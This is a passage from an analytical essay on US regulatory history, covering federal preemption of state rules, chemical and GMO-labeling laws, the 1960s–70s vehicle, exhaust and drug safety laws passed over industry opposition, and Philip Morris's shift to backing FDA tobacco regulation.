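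The two explanations fit different kinds of rule. A company can move a factory to a state with weaker pollution limits, so a state that wants strict limits has reason to seek a federal floor. A carmaker cannot escape California's emission standards by moving its factory, because the standards apply to the cars it sells there. It can avoid them only by leaving the California market or getting the law changed, so it has reason to seek a federal ceiling. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian's account therefore better explains the 1967 vehicle law, and Johnston's better explains the 1977 limits on new factories and power plants.

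### The economic case for uniform rules

The House committee that considered vehicle emissions in 1967 pointed out that carmakers fix their designs long before production and save money by making large numbers of the same car. If every state required a different engine, buyers would pay for the duplication. One national regulator may also be able to test a product more cheaply and thoroughly than fifty state agencies. Some pollution crosses state borders, and a state has little reason to pay for cleaner air in neighboring states.

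Uniform rules also have a drawback, because the benefits of a rule differ from place to place. Johnston imagines three states that each have a polluted lake. Cleaning a lake costs $100 in every state, but the benefits are $20 in the first state, $110 in the second and $150 in the third. Left alone, the second and third states clean their lakes and gain a combined $60. If a national majority requires all three to clean their lakes, the total cost is $300 and the total benefit is $280, so the country is $20 worse off than if no state had cleaned its lake.

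The lake example involves a local problem and no savings from uniform rules. Cars differ on both counts, so the argument for uniformity is stronger for products sold nationally. Even then, the argument supports a single standard but doesn't show how strict it should be. A ceiling also stops states from testing whether a stricter rule would work. Congress kept California's exemption in 1967 partly because it expected the rest of the country to benefit from the state's experiments. Buzbee (2009), in *Preemption Hard Look Review*, weighs a single preemptive regulator against several regulators with overlapping powers. California's waiver is a compromise between the two, since it allows experiments but limits the number of standards a manufacturer must meet.

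### Chemical safety in 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, left tens of thousands of chemicals on the market without requiring anyone to show they were safe. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, and for the next 25 years the agency did not use the act to ban another chemical already in use. California, Maine, Washington and other states responded with their own laws on toxic chemicals in consumer products, and about a dozen states restricted BPA, a chemical in hard plastics, in baby bottles and similar goods.

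The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, began calling for a new federal law in 2009. It wanted the EPA to review chemicals based on risk and the agency's decisions to apply nationwide. Several state attorneys general objected to early versions of the bill, which would have displaced more state law than the version that passed. Environmental groups disagreed about whether a stronger EPA was worth the loss of state power.

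Congress passed the law in June 2016, after a House vote of 403 to 12. The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines and decide, without considering cost, whether they pose an unreasonable risk. Once it restricts or clears a chemical, states generally cannot restrict the same uses because of the same risks. They also cannot add restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the agency evaluates it, which can take three years or more. But the law preserved restrictions that states had adopted before April 22, 2016, as well as actions under older statutes such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals. States can also apply for waivers.

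Federal protection clearly increased. In 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile asbestos, the last type still imported into the United States, with phase-out periods for some uses. State protection weakened in one respect, because a state that discovers a danger during a federal evaluation may have to wait for the EPA to finish before acting. The industry gained some uniformity but had to accept a more powerful regulator.

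It probably had other reasons besides state laws. Large retailers, including Walmart and Target, had begun to set their own limits on chemicals in the products they sold, and manufacturers hoped that a credible federal review would reassure these retailers. Preemption does not stop retailers from setting such limits, so reassuring them depended on the EPA being strict enough for people to trust it.

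### Labels on genetically modified food

In 2013 and 2014 Connecticut and Maine passed laws requiring labels on food made with genetic engineering, but neither law would take effect until enough nearby states did the same. Food and seed companies helped defeat ballot measures in California, Washington, Oregon and Colorado. In 2014 Vermont passed a law that did not depend on other states. From July 1, 2016, labels on packaged foods sold there had to state in words that the food was produced, partly produced or possibly produced with genetic engineering. A violation could cost $1,000 a day for each product.

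The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued Vermont and lost its bid to suspend the law. It also backed a federal bill that would have made labels voluntary and barred states from requiring them. The House passed the bill 275 to 150 in July 2015, but a similar one failed in the Senate the following March. Four months before Vermont's deadline, General Mills announced that it would put the required words on its packages nationwide because labeling for one state alone would be too expensive. Campbell Soup had already broken with the association in January and called for mandatory federal labels.

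The association then accepted a compromise, which became law on July 29, 2016. It required disclosure nationwide and preempted Vermont's law, which had taken effect four weeks earlier. Companies could disclose with words, a symbol or a digital code that shoppers would have to scan. The law set no fines, and the Department of Agriculture did not require compliance until 2022. The department's rules exempted highly refined ingredients such as sugar and oil when tests could not detect modified genetic material in them.

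The industry's offer changed much as one would expect from the heater example. While only a few states had acted, it asked for a ceiling and no mandatory labels. Once Vermont's law became nearly certain, it accepted a federal mandate it had opposed for years. The industry must have wanted more than uniformity, because General Mills had shown that a company could achieve uniformity by using Vermont's label everywhere. The federal law also let companies keep the words off the package.

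Whether consumers lost protection depends on what the labels were for. In May 2016 the National Academies of Sciences reported finding no good evidence that approved genetically modified crops were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so weaker labels probably made little difference to health. Vermont shoppers lost information they could read at a glance. Shoppers in states that would never have required a label gained some disclosure, although many would have seen Vermont's plainer wording anyway if other companies had followed General Mills.

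## Safety laws passed over the opposition of dominant firms

Food companies accepted a federal labeling law in 2016 because they expected something worse, and carmakers asked Congress for a national emission standard for much the same reason. But safety laws do not always depend on such calculations. Congress passed strict laws on drugs in 1962, vehicle safety in 1966 and car exhaust in 1970, although the leading firms had fought all three.

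### The car industry before 1966

In 1965 road accidents killed about 49,000 Americans. The federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft but left cars to the states, more than half of which had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Carmakers blamed accidents on drivers and roads.

Automakers also believed that customers would not pay for safety. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that Ford advertised a car with many safety features in 1956, and when it sold badly, the industry stopped mentioning safety in its sales pitches. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* quotes the Ford executive Lee Iacocca: "Styling sells cars and safety does not."

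If Iacocca was right, a carmaker that spent money on safety would lose customers to one that spent it on styling. A rule binding every company would have solved this problem, which gave carmakers some reason to welcome one. But they had more to lose than to gain, because restyling their cars every year was central to how they competed. According to Time, their greatest fear was that officials would start telling their stylists how to design cars. Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, cited an economic study that put the cost of the yearly restyling at more than $700 a car.

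### General Motors and Ralph Nader

In March 1965, Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator who had championed road safety as governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, advised Ribicoff's subcommittee without pay. That November, Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of ignoring known ways to protect people. Its main target was the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM). Nader said early Corvairs tended to go out of control and roll over.

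Nader distinguished a car's crash from the "second collision," when the people inside hit the steering column, dashboard or windshield. A better-designed car could make the second collision survivable even if a careless driver had caused the crash, so the industry could not rebut the demand for safer cars by blaming bad drivers.

Shortly before the book came out, GM hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find material that would discredit Nader. The detectives asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was anti-Semitic, since his parents came from Lebanon. In February 1966, the day after he testified to the subcommittee, two men at the Capitol asked a guard where Nader had gone. When the subcommittee's staff director heard about it, he told Ribicoff he thought a strong auto safety bill would now pass.

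GM said it had made only a "routine investigation" into whether Nader was working for people suing over the Corvair. At a televised hearing on March 22, GM's president, James Roche, apologized and said he had not known about the investigation at the time. The publicity turned the book into a bestseller. Nader sued, and his lawyers discovered that the lead detective had secretly recorded his instructions "to get something, somewhere, on this guy". GM settled the case for $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing.

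Congress would probably have passed some federal law without the scandal, because President Lyndon Johnson had proposed one on March 2, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. But Johnson's bill would have allowed the government to set standards, starting with 1970 models, without requiring it to do so. Ribicoff objected that manufacturers would build 50 million more cars before any rule applied. The scandal better explains why Congress made the standards mandatory and brought them forward by two years.

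### The vote and the law

John Bugas, a Ford vice president, spoke for the industry when the Senate Commerce Committee considered the bill. He proposed that carmakers police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman, and suggested that fear of antitrust prosecution had kept them from sharing safety information. The next day the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, read out a letter from the government's chief antitrust lawyer, who wrote that antitrust law did not stop carmakers from working together on safety. The lawyer also wrote that the Justice Department was investigating them for cooperating "to suppress, not to promote" devices that reduce exhaust pollution.

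The industry also wanted federal officials to work through a commission that most states had joined. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, the Justice Department replied that this would delay new safety devices and leave their timing largely to the industry. A year later the same companies asked Congress for a single national standard on emissions. States had done little about car design but were starting to act on exhaust, so in both cases the industry preferred the level of government it expected to be more lenient.

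The Senate passed the safety bill 76 to 0 in June, and the House approved the final version 365 to 0. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9, 1966. The government had to issue its first standards by the end of January 1967 and revised ones a year later, and companies could not sell new cars that failed to meet them. Manufacturers also had to tell owners about safety defects. The fine was up to $1,000 per violation, with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series of violations. If each car counted as one violation, a company fined the full $1,000 per car would reach the maximum after 400 cars, a small number for a popular model.

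Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reports that the carmakers had come around by then, but only after they found they were losing. Bugas called the law "constructive legislation". In Korpi's terms, the companies had moved from antagonists to consenters, so their late support does not show that they wanted the law. The unanimous votes also do not reflect how hard the companies had fought. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress' *Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* records that the industry opposed making the standards mandatory, which was the most important change to Johnson's bill.

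### What the carmakers predicted

In December 1966 the heads of Ford and Chrysler warned that proposed safety standards might force plants to close, according to The Press' *Safety Standards May Close Plants* (1966). Henry Ford II called many of the standards unreasonable and technically unfeasible, and said that if the company could not meet them "we'll have to close down", as quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*.

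The industry did not close down, but the two men were talking about draft rules, which they were trying to change. When the government issued the first standards, Time reported that manufacturers felt "a private sense of relief". The industry's survival shows that it could operate under the final standards, but is weaker evidence that it could have operated under the drafts.

The early cost of the standards was modest. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane 2024) estimates that the average 1968 car had $352 worth of safety equipment, in 2019 dollars, beyond what every car had in 1965. It attributes only $94 to the standards and counts the rest as voluntary, because carmakers were installing it before the government formally proposed a rule. But some of that equipment was not entirely voluntary. The federal agency that buys government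 cars had demanded 17 safety features on its 1966 models, and Time reported that carmakers were adding safety devices partly because they feared regulation.

By 2019 the figure had risen to $2,428 a car, $1,604 of it attributable to the standards. Simons and colleagues put the total cost of the equipment attributable to the standards in cars and light trucks since 1968 at $586 billion, including the extra fuel to carry its weight. The equipment saved $2.3 trillion in medical bills, lost work, property damage and other economic losses, and the benefit rises to $10.9 trillion when the value of longer and healthier lives is included.

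In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) credits its vehicle safety standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths. NHTSA both sets the standards and produced the study, so it has an interest in the result. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst point out in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that, according to the agency's own research, much of the decline in death rates would have happened without the standards. Still, even the narrower estimate of the standards' benefits is almost four times their costs. According to the magazine article *Crying Wolf*, Henry Ford II said in 1977 that cars would not have become as safe "unless there had been a Federal law".

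### The 1970 Clean Air Act

The first vehicle safety standards mostly required equipment that engineers already understood. In 1970 Congress instead set limits on car exhaust that nobody yet knew how to meet in mass production. Carmakers had to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 percent in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent in 1976 models. Senator Thomas Eagleton later told a U.S. Senate hearing that Congress had based the limits on federal health data, which called for cuts of 92.5 to 99 percent.

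Edmund Muskie of Maine led the bill through the Senate, which passed it 73 to 0. The carmakers said they could not meet the limits, but their past conduct had given legislators reason to doubt this claim. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. According to Pop History Dig's *History of Smog*, the suit alleged that no company would introduce a new control unless the others agreed. The defendants settled without admitting this. If the allegation was true, the lack of a working device did not show that one was impossible, because any company that built one would have exposed the others to demands that they do the same.

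Five manufacturers asked the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for a year. The agency refused in 1972, but a federal court told it to reconsider, and EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) granted the extra year. As Time reported, the agency also set interim standards for 1975. These were stricter in California. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that the necessary technology would have developed more slowly without the state's pressure.

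That technology was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Suppliers such as Engelhard and Corning stood to sell millions of converters or their parts, so they had a strong incentive to prove that converters worked. Honda showed in 1972 that one of its engines could meet the 1975 limits without a converter. The EPA could therefore get evidence of what was feasible from companies that would gain from a strict rule.

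Delay saved the large carmakers money. A company selling 4 million cars a year, with compliance costs of $200 a car, would save up to $800 million for each year a deadline was postponed. The law's penalty of up to $10,000 a car was also hard to use against the whole industry at once. If every large carmaker missed a deadline, the government would have to postpone it or shut them all down. According to an article in the 1975 Congressional Record, the industry accounted for 16 percent of the national product, and EPA officials weighed its survival against public health.

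In 1977 Congress again postponed the limits on hydrocarbons, to 1980, and carbon monoxide, to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. By 1981 carmakers had converters that dealt with all three pollutants. EPOnline's *Converting the masses* (1999) reports that the cars of the late 1990s were 97 percent cleaner than those of 1970, and that the nitrogen oxide limit was by then 0.4 grams per mile. The carmakers were right that the deadlines were too early, but the limits proved achievable.

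A study for the California Air Resources Board found that the equipment added significant costs in 1975 and from 1979 to 1981, when new standards took effect. Sales fell only slightly, but car prices did not seem to rise by the full cost, which suggests the companies paid part of it out of their profits. They therefore had a financial reason to resist, even though their warnings about feasibility were exaggerated.

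### The 1962 drug amendments

Since 1938, American companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices. His bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs were effective and to license patented drugs to competitors after three years.

The large drug companies said the patent provision would destroy the incentive for research. They and the American Medical Association also objected to letting officials rather than doctors decide whether a drug worked. In June 1962, administration officials and Senate aides met industry lawyers without Kefauver's knowledge and agreed on a much weaker bill.

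A month later the *Washington Post* told Americans about thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company had introduced in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere were born with missing or shortened limbs. An American company had applied in 1960 to sell the drug, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. The application was still pending when the German company withdrew the drug in November 1961. The American company had meanwhile given more than two million tablets to doctors for trials, and many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

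Congress restored much of what Kefauver had lost and passed the bill without a dissenting vote. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, and usually had to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. A new drug could no longer reach the market simply because the FDA had failed to object in time. But the companies had protected their profits on patented drugs by keeping compulsory licensing out of the law.

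The law's most important requirement, that manufacturers prove their drugs effective, had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the American market under the safety rules of 1938. Kefauver had wanted proof of effectiveness before most Americans had heard of the drug, but it took the scandal to get enough votes in Congress.

The FDA then applied the new test to about 3,400 products that it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged nearly a third of them ineffective. Some evidence also supported the industry's warning about research. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the law. How much of this drop the law caused is disputed, because introductions were already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries.

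### Why the opposition failed

| | Drugs, 1962 | Vehicle safety, 1966 | Car exhaust, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event | Thalidomide | GM's investigation of Nader | Smog and an oil spill |
| Committed legislator | Kefauver | Ribicoff | Muskie |
| Evidence from outside the industry | FDA review and foreign doctors' reports | Nader's book and crash research | Federal health data |
| Businesses that stood to gain | Few | Few at first | Converter suppliers and Honda |

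Determined legislators and good evidence were not enough to pass these laws. Kefauver had both for more than two years and was losing until July 1962. A House subcommittee had studied traffic safety since 1956 without obtaining standards for private cars. In both cases, the event that angered the public came last. It would probably have had less effect if no bill had been ready, because public anger fades and a complicated law takes a long time to write.

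No single event led to the 1970 law. Tarlock, in *Environmental Law*, lists visible smog and the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, among several causes of the environmental movement. The spill had nothing to do with cars, but it added to the demand for environmental laws.

The exposure of GM's detectives damaged the car industry's credibility. Legislators usually depend on manufacturers to tell them what is technically possible and what it will cost, and this dependence gives a dominant firm much of its influence. Once senators distrusted the carmakers, they had more reason to listen to outsiders such as Nader.

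Businesses that stood to gain were clearly important only in 1970, when Congress was asking for new technology and someone had to show that it could work. All three examples are laws that passed, so they cannot show how often similar conditions failed to produce a law.

### Laws that come before the harm

By 1965 cars had killed about 1.5 million Americans, and smog had troubled Los Angeles for more than two decades before the 1970 law. The companies could not deny these harms, so they argued about causes, remedies and deadlines. A dominant firm's opposition is harder to overcome before the harm has happened, because the firm can plausibly ask for more research. The American restrictions on CFCs in spray cans came early, but only after almost every company had stopped using the chemicals. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are also early, to the extent that they aim to prevent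 catastrophes that have not occurred.

The drug law falls in between. Americans could see the harm thalidomide did, although most of its victims lived abroad. A disaster in one country can therefore help another pass a law early.

### Whether the laws lasted

Skeptics reply that losing a vote does a dominant firm little harm, because it can weaken the law later, when the public has stopped paying attention. The vehicle safety act is the best example. Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Companies could sue before a rule took effect, and judges wanted real-world evidence that the required technology was practical. The agency could rarely supply such evidence for technology carmakers had not yet adopted.

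One of these cases concerned passive restraints, meaning air bags or automatic seat belts that protect occupants without their having to do anything. Henry Ford II and Iacocca complained to President Richard Nixon in April 1971, soon after the agency issued the rule. Cook's *The case for (some) regulation, part 2* quotes Iacocca from Nixon's secret recording as saying that "safety has really killed all our business." In 1972, a court overturned most of the rule because the test for these devices was not objective enough.

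The ruling left in place the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Ford had promoted it as an alternative to air bags. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it, so the public as well as the industry was responsible for this retreat from regulation.

NHTSA turned to recalling defective cars, and the courts and Congress supported the recalls. But a later government survey found that vehicle failure accounted for only 2.4 percent of accidents, so recalls could not replace standards that protect people in every kind of crash. Simons and colleagues estimated that the average new car had $560 worth of added safety equipment in 1974 and $552 worth in 1985.

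Mashaw and Harfst's earlier book, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, attributes this shift to the legal environment rather than to industry pressure. The two overlap, since Chrysler and Ford were among the companies that sued. In Senate testimony in 2013, Coglianese disputed that the agency had retreated from making rules, but the cost figures suggest a long pause in major new requirements for cars.

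The pause ended partly because insurers had money at stake. After the Reagan administration canceled a later rule on passive restraints, State Farm, which paid claims for injured drivers, challenged the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified canceling the rule. Air bags became more common, and by 1995 the added safety equipment in an average new car was worth $1,548.

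The drug law did not weaken in the same way. Companies sued over the FDA's review of older drugs, but in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's requirement for well-controlled studies. Some laws that companies did not oppose were also weak, including the 2016 food labeling law.

The drug and vehicle laws placed the burden of proof on different parties. A drug company had to show that a new product worked before selling it, so delay cost the company money. NHTSA had to show that a new safety standard was practical before enforcing it, and carmakers could keep selling their existing models while they fought the standard in court.

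## How to tell a firm's motives apart: Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

In August 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices that deliver a drug, nicotine. It planned to restrict advertising that reached children and to make companies label each pack as a nicotine-delivery device. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and four other cigarette companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power. Yet in 2009 Philip Morris backed a law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco and put into effect the 1996 limits on marketing to children.

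Outsiders usually have to guess why a firm changes its position like this, but they can read what Philip Morris executives told one another because a 1998 settlement with 46 states led the company to release its internal documents.

### From the lawsuit to the 2009 act

Philip Morris began to reconsider in 1998, while the case was still in court. Landman, a researcher who studied tobacco documents, summarized a confidential paper by Mark Berlind, one of the company's lawyers. The FDA had to ban any drug or medical device that was not safe and effective, and Berlind warned that applying this test to cigarettes could lead to "a new Prohibition". He recommended seeking a separate law for tobacco, under which adults could go on accepting the inherent risks of smoking and the government would check that manufacturers did not add to them.

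Philip Morris said publicly in February 2000 that it was open to some regulation (Barker 2009, *Thank You for Regulating*). A few weeks later, a Supreme Court ruling removed the immediate threat. If the company had only been responding to that threat, it should have gone back to opposing regulation, but it lobbied for a federal law for nine more years. It still had reason to expect a federal law, since members of Congress introduced at least eight tobacco bills in 2000 and 2001.

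Philip Morris favored two Republican bills in 2001, and both failed. In 2004 it endorsed a broader bill that the American Cancer Society, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups also supported. The Senate passed that bill, but it died in negotiations with the House. Lobbyists for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, circulated summaries of a similar bill before sponsors introduced it in February 2007, according to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*. The House gave final approval to the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009 by 307 votes to 97.

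The Washington Times (2009) reported that the next two largest companies, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the act and argued that it would preserve Philip Morris's market share. A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News that the act was "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". Many small manufacturers feared compliance costs that Philip Morris could absorb more easily. Macedoni and Weinberger recall that critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

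The nickname had some basis. Advertising limits hurt a well-known brand less than one trying to win customers. Companies could also keep selling any product that was on the market on February 15, 2007, but needed the FDA's permission for most newer ones. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argued that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it. But the exemption for older products also covered Reynolds's Camel and Lorillard's Newport, so it protected those companies from newcomers too. Reynolds and Lorillard stood to lose the chance to win over Marlboro smokers with new products and advertising.

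### What the documents show

McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, examined about 3,000 documents, most of them from 2000 and 2001, and concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its image. In the late 1990s its own polls found that nearly half of Americans viewed it unfavorably, which hurt its share price, political influence and staff morale. In March 2001 a senior vice president, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company in the public's eyes. A poll that month suggested that this could work. When people learned that the company supported FDA regulation, the proportion who viewed it unfavorably fell from 50 to 35 percent.

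Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable. They expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write milder rules than a later Democratic one would, so they preferred to act at once.

Philip Morris would support regulation only if the new law kept the clause in the cigarette labeling act that blocked some smokers' lawsuits. When its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a senator's staff planned to repeal the clause, he told them the company would do "everything in our power to kill this bill". The company's March 2001 policy paper did not mention this condition. Later, when defending itself against a federal racketeering suit, the company cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed. The judge ruled against it in 2006.

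Philip Morris publicly stressed predictability as its reason for supporting regulation. It had tested possible explanations on twelve focus groups, which found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. An internal memo then listed "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages. Predictability may still have been a real motive, but the company's statements are poor evidence of it because the company chose them for their plausibility.

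McDaniel and Malone found that Philip Morris welcomed its rivals' opposition, which made the company look reasonable by comparison. Another memo, quoted in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*, called the dispute a chance for the company to distinguish itself from its competitors as "a good corporate citizen". This advantage over rivals comes from reputation, not from raising their costs. McDaniel and Malone report nothing about driving competitors out of the market.

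The lack of any mention of exclusion is weaker evidence than it looks. One of McDaniel and Malone's three initial search terms was "societal alignment", the company's name for its image plan, so their search was more likely to find documents about image than about market share. Lawyers also had good reason to discourage employees from writing that a law would eliminate competitors, since the company's opponents in an antitrust case could use such a document. By 2000, Philip Morris employees knew that outsiders might one day read the company's files. The collection also contained only 115 of the company's documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so researchers cannot use it to determine why the company moved to the broader bill.

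The company's conditions for supporting regulation suggest that concern for smokers' health was not a leading motive. It did not want the FDA to be able to make cigarettes taste unappealing. It also wanted the agency to judge less risky cigarettes by their benefit to individual smokers, even if selling them led fewer people to quit.

### Market share and smoking after 2009

Philip Morris had 50.4 percent of the American cigarette market at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, and still had about half in 2014, according to Altria's *2014 Annual Report*. Its rivals had predicted this, but nobody knows what its share would have been without the act. The first year is especially hard to interpret because a large federal tax increase took effect less than three months before the act became law, and Altria reported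 that tax increases had reduced sales.

Small manufacturers survived. Discount brands from companies outside the three largest had 16 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, up 0.7 percentage points in a year, according to Altria's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026).

Stronger competition came from e-cigarettes. Nearly all of them reached the market after February 2007, so they needed the FDA's permission once the agency extended its rules to them in 2016. Many companies sold them without it. Altria said in January 2026 that illicit products made up more than 70 percent of the category (CSP Daily News, 2026). A barrier to entry does little for a dominant firm if newcomers can ignore it, and it can even hurt a firm that complies when they don't.

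About 21 percent of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 12 percent in 2022, according to federal surveys. But smoking had been falling since the 1960s, and higher taxes and e-cigarettes also affected smoking rates after the 2009 act. In 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, which the act had barred the FDA from doing. Two of the act's strongest provisions can explain little of the decline, because lawsuits kept its graphic warnings off cigarette packs for more than ten years, and in the act's first fifteen years the FDA never used its power to order a cut in nicotine. The limits on marketing to children may have helped, but the national figures cannot show how much.

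It is also unclear who gained the most influence over the FDA. Before the act passed, Barker described an almost identical bill as an example of big business capturing regulation. Weiss (2024) argues in *The Regulatory Capture of FDA Tobacco Policy* that a coalition of tobacco control groups captured the agency's policy instead.

### Five tests for outsiders

Few firms' internal files ever become public, but the Philip Morris case suggests five questions that outsiders can try to answer without them.

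One test is whether the firm backs a specific text or only the principle of regulation. In 2000 Philip Morris called for "tough" but "reasonable" regulation and said it would rather listen than make specific proposals, which committed it to almost nothing. Its endorsement of the 2004 bill was more informative, because anyone could read what it was agreeing to. But a firm can safely endorse a bill it expects to fail, and McDaniel and Malone suspect that Philip Morris knew the 2004 bill would not pass. Early in a debate there may also be no text to endorse, so a firm that speaks only of principles is not necessarily stalling.

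One test of a firm's motives is whether the rule binds the firm itself, since a firm loses little by supporting restrictions on others. The 2009 act bound Philip Morris and made it the largest contributor to the FDA's tobacco program, because companies pay fees in proportion to their sales. But a rule can bind a firm without hurting it much. The program was estimated to cost up to $700 million a year by 2019, or about 4 cents for each pack sold in 2008, and every manufacturer would have a similar cost per pack to pass on to smokers. The test can also be unfair to a firm that asks for rules on others because the danger really does come from them.

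One test of a firm's motives is whether it supports enforcement and later tightening. Philip Morris tried from the start to limit what the FDA could do in future. In a 2001 policy paper, the company said that no standard should make cigarettes unappealing. Health groups objected that a company could then cite any small fall in smoking as proof that a standard had gone too far. In 2015 Philip Morris and two competitors sued the FDA over guidance that required the agency's approval for some packaging changes.

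However, a firm may have a good reason to resist a particular tightening of the rules, and in 2016 a court partly agreed with the companies. Support for enforcement can also be a poor guide to a firm's motives. Altria would gain customers if the FDA removed illicit e-cigarettes from stores, so its calls for enforcement are weak evidence that it worries about the safety of these products.

One way to judge a firm's motives is to see whether it takes the same position in public and in private, and in every legislature. Outsiders can compare its testimony in different states and check what its trade associations ask for. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to oppose Massachusetts rules that would have made it disclose ingredients. The company was still fighting the state's disclosure law in court in 2001, when its pollsters were testing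 ingredient disclosure as an argument for federal regulation.

An inconsistency like this can have an innocent explanation. A company may sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, and Massachusetts wanted ingredient lists for each brand, which the companies regarded as trade secrets. A firm may also hide its support for a bill rather than its opposition. In 2001 Parrish told the *Washington Post* that Philip Morris had "significant problems" with a bill sponsored by Representative Tom Davis of Virginia. Meanwhile, the company's public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points and a newspaper article to help Davis promote the bill. Philip Morris did not want to appear to be dictating terms to Congress, so its public statements understated how much it wanted the bill.

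One test of a firm's sincerity is whether it backs a rule that it can expect to lose by. Such costly support is better evidence than anything the firm says. The heater company would give costly support if it backed the $10 million valve when it faced no ban or lawsuits and expected no other gain. Philip Morris did give up several of its early demands.

| | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 act did |
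|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| Terms such as "light" | Keep them | Banned them |
| Nicotine | Bar the FDA from eliminating it | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| State limits on cigarette marketing | Keep the federal law that blocked them | Allowed many of them |

These were losses compared with the company's opening position, but not necessarily compared with the law it could otherwise have expected. By 2009 Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Glantz and colleagues thought that health advocates could have won a stronger law than the one they had negotiated years earlier. Investors did not expect the law to hurt Philip Morris. MoneyWeek's *How Big Tobacco will benefit from US anti-smoking laws* told its readers that regulation would make it harder for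 rivals to compete and that Altria's dividend looked safe.

Spending money to get a rule adopted is not costly support in this sense. Altria accounted for $83 million of the $155 million that the tobacco industry had spent on lobbying since 2003, according to the Washington Examiner, but a firm will also spend heavily on a rule it expects to profit from. A firm can even lose money from a rule it backed for profit, if its managers forecast badly. The test can also be too strict, because managers who expect to profit from a rule may still care about the harm it prevents.

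### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm's allies do not reveal its motives. Cancer and heart charities can support the same bill as a cigarette company even if the company doesn't share their aims. In Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, the two groups can support the same Sunday closing law without sharing a motive or even talking to each other, and regulators are content because such laws are easy to administer. Yandle thought these alliances were most successful when the public was already worried about a problem, such as alcohol, and the proposed solution also moved money to an organized group.

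In 2009 the health groups were the Baptists and Philip Morris was the bootlegger. The health groups would have wanted FDA regulation whether the company was acting from greed, fear of lawsuits or remorse, so their support is no evidence of the company's motive.

The two sides were also less separate than in Yandle's example. Glantz and colleagues describe the act as a compromise between Philip Morris and health organizations that saw no other way to give the FDA authority over tobacco. The alliance itself was valuable to Philip Morris, which wanted to look legitimate. Shortly after the 2004 bill failed, a Philip Morris executive said at a public meeting that the company had "partnered" with the leading health organizations. The organizations wrote to demand that it stop calling itself their partner.

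Yandle later added in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* that consumer and environmental groups may not know an industry well enough to see that a rule will reduce competition. The health groups of 2009 probably did know, because Philip Morris's rivals had been complaining loudly that the law would have this effect. The groups evidently judged that the law was worth the loss of competition.

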